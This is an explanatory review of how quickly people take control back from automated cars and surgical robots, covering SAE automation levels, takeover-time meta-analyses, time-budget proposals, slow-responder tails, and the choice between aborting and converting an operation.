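# Human takeover from autonomous systems in emergencies: how long it takes, and when to convert rather than abort

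## What does it mean for a person to take over from an automated system?

A takeover is the transfer of a task from an automated system to a person while the task is under way. Cars that drive themselves for part of a trip rely on takeovers, and hospitals that use surgical robots have to plan for similar transfers. Many takeovers are routine, such as a driver resuming control before a motorway exit. The difficult ones follow a fault or a situation the machine cannot handle, and the person may have only seconds to act.

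A driver on a motorway might be reading her phone while the car drives when one of its radar sensors fails. A chime sounds, a message tells her to take the wheel, and the car begins to slow. She has to put down the phone, look at the road, work out what is going on and start driving.

A surgeon removing a gallbladder with a robot is in a different position. He sits at a console a few steps from the patient, and his hand movements steer instruments inside the patient's abdomen. If one of the robot's arms develops a fault and the machine locks, he loses the use of his instruments while they are still inside the patient. He isn't taking over from an automated system, because no software was doing the operation.

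People use the word "takeover" both when a driver takes control from an automated car and when a surgeon takes over from a surgical robot. The driver needs to turn her attention back to the road, whereas the surgeon was already paying attention and needs another way to reach the patient.

### The steps of a takeover and its two clocks

*When Context Dominates* (2026), a paper on drivers' readiness to take control, treats a takeover as a process, partly mental and partly physical, that takes time to unfold. It has roughly seven steps:

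1. The system, or a person nearby, detects that something is wrong.
2. The system issues a takeover request, the signal by which it asks a person to take control.
3. The person stops doing anything else and looks up.
4. The person works out what is happening.
5. Hands and feet move to the controls. In an operating room the whole body may have to move.
6. The person makes a first deliberate control action, such as braking.
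7. The person brings the system under stable control.

Step 4 means rebuilding situation awareness. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a widely used model by Endsley, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises that the traffic ahead has stopped, and foresees that the lorry behind her may not stop in time.

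The steps overlap, and a driver can have both hands on the wheel before she knows what the alarm was about, so it is hard to say when a takeover has happened. An international standard, ISO 21959:2020, measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, with her hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button for manual mode. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure until her first conscious input, which experimenters usually identify by the steering wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving past 10 percent.

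The later endpoint is better for emergencies, because a driver who has grabbed the wheel but is still confused has not yet acted on the danger. However, a 2-degree threshold cannot distinguish a deliberate swerve from a startled jerk. Takeover time here therefore means the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the person's first deliberate control action.

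The time budget also starts at the takeover request, but it runs until the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h issues a request 220 metres before a stationary lorry, giving the driver a time budget of roughly 8 seconds. If her hands reach the wheel after 1.5 seconds and she first brakes after 3, her takeover time is 3 seconds. At her original speed, she would then be about 5 seconds from the lorry, and she has to stop or steer around it within the remaining distance.

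Liang and colleagues turn this into a rule for designers:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is a margin that the designer adds in advance to the system's predicted takeover time. It covers prediction errors and gives the driver room to manoeuvre. The time budget ends at the "system boundary", the point beyond which the automation cannot cope. This is also the point of harm if a lorry is in the lane, but it may not be if the car is leaving the area that its software covers.

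Neither clock covers step 1. If the car notices the lorry two seconds late, the driver's takeover time may be just as short as before, but she has two seconds less to respond. Takeover time also excludes step 7. How well the person controls the system after that first action is called takeover quality, which researchers measure by collisions, harsh braking or errors.

### Levels of automation on the road and in surgery

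How much attention a driver must pay depends on what the car is supposed to do for itself. The usual scale for describing this comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE International, an association of engineers, published jointly with the standards body ISO in 2021. The scale divides up the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Most automated features work only within an "operational design domain", a set of conditions such as traffic jams on motorways or the streets of one city centre.

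Medical robots had no such scale when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed one with the same six numbers.

| Level | Driving (SAE) | Medical robots (Yang and colleagues, 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency | The robot follows the user's commands |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest | The robot guides or assists, while the human keeps continuous control |
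| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, and the driver supervises | The robot performs a task that the human starts, such as a row of stitches |
| 3 | The system does all the driving in its domain, but a person must respond to a takeover request | The robot generates strategies, and the human selects or approves one |
| 4 | The system does all the driving in its domain and can bring itself to a safe stop | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
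| 5 | The system does all the driving without being limited to a particular domain | The robot performs an entire operation with no human |

For road vehicles, the main change in the driver's role comes at Level 3. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, a person using a Level 3 feature has no obligation to watch the road or supervise the system, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the whole time, even if their hands and feet are idle.

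Two examples in the SAE standard show the difference. In one, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature. The feature displays a message and switches itself off at the same moment, and the driver, who should have been watching anyway, must steer immediately. In the other, a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 system. The system issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the person gets ready. Those seconds make it acceptable for her to look away, so the standard's wording, "at least several seconds", is rather loose. In a third example, there is no request. A tyre bursts, and the person feels through the car that something is badly wrong and takes over, so the takeover time is measured from the burst.

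A Level 4 system must be able to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car may still let a person take over, but its designers may block this if they think intervention would make a crash more likely.

The levels describe the roles that designers assign, not how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is still responsible for watching it. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) collects criticisms of the scale. The one that matters most for takeovers is that some Level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes them hard for users to tell apart from Level 3. Kim and colleagues also note that the standard calls its levels "nominal rather than ordinal",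 meaning that they label different arrangements, although nearly everyone reads them as a ranking.

The same level number in the table means different things for driving and surgery. An international technical report on medical equipment, described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, breaks autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In those terms, Level 3 on the driving scale is mostly about who monitors, and Level 3 on the surgical scale is about who generates the plan. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives Level 3 to a robot that plans how to cut a patient's bone for an implant and then mills it automatically. The surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool throughout, whereas a Level 3 driver may be watching a film.

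The surgical scales assign different levels to even the most common robots. Most robots used in routine soft-tissue surgery are teleoperated, meaning that a person at a separate console controls them directly. Yang and colleagues (2017) put teleoperated robots at Level 0. Lee and colleagues use a scale that starts at Level 1, where they place most of the surgical robots cleared in the United States. The da Vinci, the most widely used system according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, passes on the surgeon's gestures and cannot act without them. The US Food and Drug Administration states in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device is "not actually a robot".

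Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, explain that automation arrived first in bone surgery because bone keeps its shape while soft tissue shifts, so a plan based on a scan still fits the bone once the operation begins. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, report that nobody has yet reached full autonomy and that artificial intelligence in robotic surgery still mainly assists clinicians.

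### Inside a robotic operating room

In open surgery, the surgeon works through a long incision. In laparoscopic surgery, staff insert a camera and long thin instruments through ports (narrow tubes in small cuts), and the surgeon moves the instruments by hand. Da Vinci-type robotic surgery also uses ports, but mechanical arms hold the camera and most of the instruments.

The equipment has three parts. The surgeon sits at the console, with forehead against a padded bar and eyes in a binocular viewer, as *Robotic assisted minimally invasive surgery* describes. In this position the surgeon sees the inside of the patient but nothing of the room, and a sensor detects whether the surgeon's head is in place, as Levendovics and colleagues explain. The patient cart stands beside the operating table and carries three or four arms. Another cart holds supporting equipment such as the camera's light source.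 Some newer robots differ. For example, the Carina, described in *Early clinical experience with the Carina robotic platform in urologic surgery*, has several small carts instead of a single large one.

Before the surgeon can start, the team has to dock the robot. *Implementation of robotic rectal surgery training programme* describes the routine for rectal operations. Staff tilt the patient about 22 degrees head down and a little to the right, place the ports (tubes into the body for the camera and instruments), and bring the cart up from the patient's left. They insert the camera and point it at the target, and the cart adjusts the position of its overhead boom. Then they attach the remaining arms to their ports and insert the instruments. From then on, a large machine stands over the patient with its arms fixed to the ports.

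The people around the operating table are the bedside team. *Initial Experience with the Saroa Surgical System in Robot-Assisted Hysterectomy* reports operations in which a first assistant stood on the patient's left to apply suction, hold tissue aside and exchange instruments. A second assistant stood between the patient's legs, a scrub nurse across from the first assistant, and the anaesthesiologist at the head. Bedside staff work by hand, often through their own ports. *Step-by-Step Description of Standardized Technique for Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy* describes an operation to remove part of the pancreas, which typically uses four ports for the robot and two for laparoscopic assistance.

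The surgeon's console usually stands in the non-sterile part of the room, as Yip and Das note of the da Vinci. Unlike the rest of the surgical team, the surgeon in charge therefore cannot touch the patient without first getting up, crossing the room and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. *Advancements and outcomes of robotic-assisted surgery in pediatric patients* describes teams that drew up a 1:36 scale model of the operating room for each procedure, partly to make sure that staff could reach the child in an emergency.

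### Taking over the machine, or replacing it

When the driver puts down her phone and steers, control passes from software to a person, but the machine stays the same. The wheel, pedals and brakes all work and are already within her reach. Similarly, if a surgical robot is sewing a row of stitches automatically and the surgeon dislikes what she sees, she can stop it and finish the row herself from the same console.

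When a surgical robot locks, the surgeon or a colleague must carry on with other tools, and the robot is in the way. The team may have to perform an emergency undocking, the rapid removal of the robot's instruments and arms so that staff can reach the patient. Step 5 of the takeover, which only requires the driver to move her hands a short distance, here involves several people and heavy equipment. Someone at the bedside may well take the first deliberate action before the surgeon gets there.

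Driving terminology does not make this distinction. BSI's *Handover* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, covers the transfer of the driving task between a human driver and an automated system, in either direction. It does not cover a person taking over with different equipment, which is seldom necessary in a car. Surgical teams can need to do this, so takeover times measured in drivers cannot be used as the time a surgical team needs to replace a robot. Both kinds of takeover can also happen within minutes of each other, if a surgeon stops an automated task, continues by hand from the console, and then loses the use of the robot altogether.

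### Abort, conversion and fail-operational design

The fallback is whatever the system and the people around it do once normal automated operation can no longer continue. The SAE standard uses the word more narrowly, to mean that the person drives on or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, or that the system brings it to that condition by itself. The wider sense is more useful for surgery, because the task can also continue by other means.

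Aborting means ending the task before it is finished, whether or not somebody resumes it later. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless Level 4 car develops a fault in a city centre. It turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help, leaving its passengers safe but short of their destination.

Conversion means continuing the same task by another modality after the first has failed or become unsafe. A modality is a way for people or machines to carry out a task. Robotic, laparoscopic and open surgery, for example, are three modalities for removing a gallbladder. If the robot locks and the surgeon removes the gallbladder with hand-held laparoscopic instruments, the team has converted. Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, lists conversion to other techniques among the serious risks of surgery with its robots, because it can lengthen the operation and increase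 complications. But conversion also benefits the patient by allowing the team to finish the operation.

A system is fail-operational if it can still perform its essential function after a fault, perhaps in reduced form. The standard describes a Level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup supply to reach a minimal risk condition. The car can still steer and brake, though perhaps only at low speed.

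Abort and conversion are choices about the task, while "fail-operational" describes a machine, so the terms can apply together. The car on backup power is fail-operational, and it uses its remaining function to abort. A parked car is usually stable, but a patient with a bleeding vessel is not, so a surgeon who only wants to stop may have to convert first to close the vessel.

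## How long do people take to regain control?

In experiments, drivers take about three seconds on average to regain control of an automated car. Nearly all of those experiments used simulators, and more than half of the situations were urgent, so the average mostly reflects hurried responses. When there is no hurry, drivers can take more than 25 seconds to do the same task.

### The 2019 meta-analysis

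Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each experiment, drivers with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals had to take control from a system at Level 2 or above, after either a takeover request or a critical event on the road. The 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Because each time is an average over a group, individual drivers must have varied at least as widely. Some later papers mistakenly describe the averages as 520 individual takeovers.

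To find out why average takeover times differ so much, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within a single experiment, such as drivers holding a phone and drivers without one. Everything else in such a pair stays the same, so the phone probably causes any difference.

Few experiments compare any given pair of conditions, so the meta-analysis also reports correlations across all 520 average takeover times. These correlations can mislead. Across experiments, drivers who received a takeover request took longer than drivers who received none (2.75 seconds against 2.40). But within the experiments that compared the two, drivers who received a request were 0.58 seconds faster. This is probably because experiments without a request tended to study Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already watching the road.

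Finally, they fitted a statistical model to all the averages to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant and allowing for differences between experiments. The model's baseline is a driver at Level 3 who is looking at a mounted screen, hears a request to take over and is at most 8 seconds from a collision. It predicts that this driver will take over in 2.15 seconds.

| Change in conditions | Average difference inside experiments | Change in the model's prediction |
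|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low urgency instead of high) |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | −0.35 s (vibration added to sound) |

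The effects in the two columns have the same direction but often differ in size. The large time savings from sound and vibration are each based on five or fewer experiments, so the model's smaller figures are safer to use.

The table omits age because Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect. This is surprising, since older people generally react more slowly, and some of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. One explanation the researchers offer is that older drivers are more cautious and so take over promptly even when they don't have to.

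### Hands, eyes and alarms

A driver who is holding a phone has to put it down before she can steer. In another experiment by Zhang's group, moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than noticing the takeover request and making sense of it.

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, reached a similar conclusion using only Level 3 experiments. Having to put something away slowed drivers by about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much takeover times spread around their mean), while a task that occupied their eyes slowed them by about 0.3. If the standard deviation were 1.5 seconds, those delays would be roughly 0.9 and 0.5 seconds. It mattered very little whether the task made mental demands similar to those of driving.

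Shi and Bengler also found that drivers who had been busy with another task were slower to take over than drivers who had only been monitoring the car, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Doing something else is one of the main reasons people want Level 3, so experiments in which drivers only monitor the car underestimate how long a Level 3 takeover takes.

Both groups advise keeping drivers' hands free. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover could occur and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead. Shi and Bengler add that a car could have a place to drop a book or a cup quickly.

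The type of alarm matters less, as long as it isn't purely visual. A driver watching a film can miss a message on the dashboard, or see it and not think it urgent. Liang and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Yoon and others (2019) that tested every combination of visual, sound and vibration alerts. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds after a visual request, 2.23 after a sound and 2.18 after a vibration. The fastest combination was a visual request with vibration, at 1.88 seconds, and adding sound to that did not help. The slowest and fastest times differ by about half a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres.

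Some designers have tried alarms that indicate where the danger is. According to Zhang and colleagues, these alarms don't make drivers respond any faster, though they may help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. The researchers conclude that preparing and training drivers would help more than inventing new alarms. The effect of practice supports this conclusion, since drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

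### What the later reviews change

The 2019 analysis is still the largest, but its experiments date from 2018 or earlier. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies of takeovers from Levels 2 and 3. Like the earlier results, theirs link takeover requests to shorter takeover times, in their case 65 percent shorter. They also agree that people take longer when they have more time, but only by 1.8 percent for each additional second of time budget. At that rate, ten more seconds would lengthen a 3-second takeover by a little over half a second.

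The two reviews differ on how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had to take other vehicles into account were slower, which makes sense because they have more to look at before acting. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 11 percent shorter with each step up in traffic volume, and suggest that drivers in heavy traffic are more alert.

Experiments that directly vary the traffic give some support to Zhang and colleagues. In one by Körber and others (2016), which Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. Older drivers' times rose by about the same amount. But the drivers had no choice about when to look up, and a driver in real traffic might glance at the road more often when it's crowded, so both groups of researchers could be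 right about different situations.

Sekadakis and Yannis also link urgent takeover requests to takeover times that are 37 percent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency makes people faster. The findings may not conflict, because an urgent-sounding request is different from an urgent situation. But Sekadakis and Yannis's regression across studies has the same weakness as Zhang's correlations. It also links longer takeovers to samples with unequal numbers of men and women, and it is hard to see how that could slow anyone down. Where comparisons within experiments differ from comparisons across studies, I would put more weight on those within experiments.

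In their Delft review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of them interrelated. They conclude that no single figure could apply to every driver and situation. They offer no new average and ask instead how much time a car should give its driver.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and took control when the car prompted them. According to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an article in the engineering magazine Eureka, the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph (about 113 km/h) and the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers reading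 a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

In experiments with much tighter limits, drivers also took longer when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues repeat figures for the most common time budgets from Eriksson and Stanton's review of earlier work. On average, drivers took 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds available, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6, and 3.04 with 7. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, the longest average in the 2019 analysis.

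These drivers were just as capable of acting quickly, but less motivated to. Zhang and colleagues take this distinction from Summala's review of research on braking in ordinary cars. A driver with a minute to spare can check her mirrors, adjust her seat and finish her sentence before taking the wheel, so her takeover time measures how long she chose to take. Her takeover time in an emergency is closer to a measure of how fast she can act.

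People tend to take longer to regain control when they have more time to do so, but not always. When Wu and others (2024) raised the time budget from 3 to 7 to 11 seconds, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 to 2.98 to 3.47 seconds, but at 15 seconds it fell to 3.08. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference in takeover time between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds. Both experiments are in the Delft review.

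A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was alert, or that she had no time to look before she swerved. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeovers went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. Some of this must be because dangerous situations make people hurry, so slowing drivers down wouldn't necessarily make them safer. But a designer could minimise takeover time by issuing every request at the last moment, which would be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues say that a low average takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a goal, and recommend sensors with a longer range.

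Eriksson and Stanton warned against using data from critical situations to set the lead time for ordinary ones, as The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports. *When there is no rush to take over* examines one ordinary situation, a planned motorway exit, with takeover requests that come in several stages so that drivers can prepare at their own pace.

### How much time should the car give?

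Liang and colleagues propose that, for a driver who needs a given takeover time, the outcome follows an upside-down U as the time budget grows. They include both safety and the driver's experience in the outcome. If the budget is much shorter than she needs, she overreacts or crashes. With more time she can understand the situation, and the outcome improves until it peaks. Beyond the peak, more time does not improve safety, and the outcome slowly gets worse because the takeover becomes inefficient. A driver who sees no reason for an early request may even mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

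The peak would come later for a driver who needs longer to take over, so the outcome would depend on both takeover time and time budget. If this relationship holds, a car could predict how long its driver will need and set the time budget to match.

The rising side of the curve is easy to believe, but the falling side has much weaker support. Liang and colleagues tabulate nine experiments that compared two or more time budgets. In six of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, so those experiments cannot locate a peak. Liang and colleagues also average these recommendations to get a buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That average has the same problem, because it depends partly on which budgets the researchers happened to test.

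Other findings on whether more warning time is better are mixed. In an experiment on two-stage warnings by J. Zhang and others (2025), drivers preferred a 7-second interval between the stages, and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds. Older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15 seconds. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) compared requests made 18 and 9 seconds before a possible collision on a test track, and concluded that the earlier requests led to safer responses.

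The Delft group has since run its own experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). It put 57 people in a simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. Each person faced nine takeovers, in empty, light or denser traffic, while doing a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. The request always came 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash scene in its lane, and nobody hit it. Drivers who had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first deliberate action braked more gently, worried less and were more satisfied than drivers who had less time left.

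Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that 5 to 6 seconds is about the right buffer. However, the time budget was always 7 seconds, so a driver could only have a 6-second buffer by taking over within 1 second. The result could simply mean that people who respond quickly also drive well. The experiment also could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds, where extra time is supposed to do harm.

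After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Their preferred budget fitted a straight line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Subtracting the takeover time from both sides gives a preferred buffer of 6.14 seconds minus 0.14 times the takeover time. So slower drivers wanted a longer budget but almost the same buffer, or even a slightly shorter one. This goes against the group's own review, which suggested that slower drivers need a larger margin.

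Liang and colleagues use these answers to derive a rule in which the car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule came 13 percent closer to drivers' stated preferences than a fixed 7 seconds did, but no driver has yet tried it. It also, oddly, gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.5 seconds would get 8.8.

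A proper test would vary the time budget. Liang and colleagues suggest doing this in a high-fidelity simulator, because some of the budgets would be dangerously short. Researchers would test budgets from far too short to far too long, scaled to how long people need in similar conditions, and vary the tasks and traffic to produce a range of takeover times. They would combine measures such as distance from a collision with drivers' ratings of comfort and workload into one score, and find the curve that fits best. If the score rises and then stays flat, long budgets do no real harm, and the car should request a takeover as early as its sensors allow. The measures need careful weighting, because drivers' annoyance at the wait could lower the score by itself.

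In her doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) still calls the relationship hypothetical and restricts it to planned, low-urgency takeovers, such as those prompted by the end of a motorway zone, roadworks or bad weather that the car can detect well ahead. If the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, the car can't give the driver a generous time budget, and she argues that it needs an automatic fallback instead.

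### The slowest drivers

A time budget based on the average driver is too short for drivers who are much slower. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a summary of Eriksson and Stanton's work, therefore advises designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average. Takeover times can't fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit, so their distribution has a long tail of slow responses.

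A calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that they follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The bell curve's own mean μ and standard deviation σ are:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ² / 2 ≈ 0.987

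Ninety-nine percent of takeovers happen within e^(μ + 2.326σ), or about 8 seconds. About 0.3 percent take more than 10 seconds, which is how long Mercedes-Benz gives drivers to resume control, according to Liang's thesis. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 108 metres in 3 seconds and 361 metres in 10.

At a rate of one in 370, if a fleet of cars issued a million takeover requests, about 2,700 drivers would still not have acted after 10 seconds.

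The mean alone doesn't show how common very slow takeovers are. If the standard deviation were 3 seconds instead of 1.5, with the mean still at 3 seconds, about 3 percent of takeovers would last more than 10 seconds, more than ten times as many as before. In practice, the standard deviation tends to rise with the mean (Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82), so a change that slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

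Experiments are badly suited to finding these people, partly because many have about 20 participants. With the illustrative figures, an experiment that recorded one takeover from each of 20 drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of including one that took more than 10 seconds. Some drivers never responded, and researchers generally left them out of the average because there was no takeover time to record. The lognormal curve also doesn't cover a driver who has fallen asleep. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use their analysis to estimate the likelihood of crashes or to set a generally safe time budget.

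### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the 2019 analysis used a real car. Simulators could distort the times in either direction. People know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to react. Two of the 2019 researchers point out in a set of slides that people also know they are in an experiment (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*). They are likely to be waiting for something to happen, which may make them faster.

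The second distortion is probably large. Drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people in several conditions. In the Delft experiment, a request came within a minute of the automation starting. A commuter whose car has driven her to work without incident for months has much less reason to expect one.

Field tests give shorter times than simulators. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers testing automated cars in California, in which each manufacturer's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But a person testing a car has good reason to watch it closely, so we can infer little from these figures about how quickly a driver who is reading would take over.

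In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Flannagan studied 30 ordinary drivers on public roads. Each driver received four requests to take over, after five or six minutes of automated driving during which they could do other things. All of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Drivers were already looking at the road ahead for 38 percent of the requests. Their responses were more closely related to where they were looking than to how many requests they had already had, so practice may matter less on the road than in simulators.

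That is reassuring, but 30 drivers and 120 requests are too few to establish how often someone takes longer. Even if 2 percent of takeovers took more than 10 seconds, a study of that size would have roughly a 9 percent chance of recording none.

*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) studied another 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, in a car whose automation the researchers simulated. Liang and colleagues count this study among those that found a long tail of slow responses, so the tail also occurs outside driving simulators.

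Almost all of this research is about cars. Martens and Zhang note that few studies have looked at trucks, which take longer to stop and whose drivers might spend a whole working day waiting for a request to take over.

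## Why can a fast takeover still go wrong?

A driver can brake within two seconds of an alarm and still not know what she is braking for. The alarm is enough to make her grab the wheel and slow down, but deciding whether to brake, swerve or carry on takes all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating), each of which builds on the one before. Reaching for the wheel is a practised movement that depends on none of them, so she can do it before she is ready to make that decision.

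The takeover request itself can make a driver look away from the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) recorded where 30 Volvo employees looked on public roads around Gothenburg. An experimenter secretly drove from the back seat, so the car seemed to drive itself. The request was a tone and a dashboard message, and drivers had six seconds to respond by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. They were looking at the road in 37 percent of cases when the request came, but in only 8 percent one second later, because most had turned to the dashboard to read the message. In three quarters of the takeovers, they looked at the dashboard at least twice.

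The drivers took about 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they usually did in manual driving, a little over 70 percent of the time. A driver who pressed the buttons at six seconds would have driven for another nine, or about 200 metres at 80 km/h, while looking at the road less than usual. The study included no staged hazards, so it can't show how many these drivers would have missed.

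In a simulator experiment reported in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016), drivers worked on a task inside the car for a minute or more without looking up. A tone then signaled them to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a place where a hazard might emerge. Drivers who had been in control all along detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than drivers who got 4 seconds. The returning drivers needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had been in control throughout. Four seconds is longer than the average takeover time of about three, so a driver could take over promptly and still miss a hazard.

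Takeover time is also a poor measure of how well the driver understands the situation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner. But awareness explained little more of the variation in takeover time after controlling for another factor.

### Driving a car from a surgeon's console

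Levendovics and colleagues at Óbuda University in Budapest tested the connection between awareness and collisions using a driving simulator connected to the console of a da Vinci surgical robot. They attached pieces of a 3D-printed steering wheel to the two hand controllers, used software to restrict the controllers to a circular path, and added sensors that turned the foot pedals into an accelerator and a brake. The console suited the experiment because drivers can't see the road when their heads are outside the viewer.

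The participants were 15 licensed drivers, 13 of them men, aged 21 to 34. Each had one minute of practice. The simulated car then drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant, with their head outside the viewer, typed a text message on a phone. An alarm sounded and the software gave up control 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road from behind a vending machine if the alarm was true and stayed on the pavement if it was false. The researchers told participants they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily.

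Participants completed four scenarios in the same order, all at the same place on the map. After each one, they rated their satisfaction and answered questions about what they had seen, such as the cause of the emergency, the speed limit and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. Their awareness score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The researchers also recorded collisions and takeover times.

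| Scenario | Alarm | Oncoming car | Participants who identified the cause of the alarm | Correlation between awareness and collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | No | 12 of 15 | Not significant |
| 2 | False | Yes | 11 of 15 | Not significant |
| 3 | True | Yes | 12 of 15 | −0.60 |
| 4 | False | No | 9 of 15 | −0.55 |

Takeover time barely differed between runs that ended in a collision (2.82 seconds on average) and those that didn't (2.70 seconds). The awareness score differed more, at 2.79 with a collision and 3.87 without. Driving experience had no measurable effect on takeover time, awareness or collisions.

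Most collisions were with the kerb, and they were most frequent in the second scenario, where the alarm was false and nobody had stepped into the road. In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues report a seven-person pilot of the same experiment that helps to explain this. By the time participants looked into the viewer, the car had begun to drift out of its lane, so they always had to steer immediately. The software stopped steering whether or not the alarm was true, so even a false alarm created an emergency.

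Levendovics and colleagues conclude that how well a takeover goes depends on understanding the situation, and that perceiving it may not be enough. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it. Many of the questions tested whether people had noticed details such as a bus stop or a row of houses, and the score doesn't separate noticing from understanding. Participants also answered after the event, when a crash could have affected what they remembered.

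The statistical evidence is also weak. Across all the runs, the association between awareness and collisions could plausibly be chance (p = 0.078), even though that calculation treats 60 takeovers by 15 people as independent. The correlations in the last two scenarios have p-values of 0.019 and 0.033. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither is below 0.0125, the threshold after a standard correction for testing four scenarios (0.05 divided by four).

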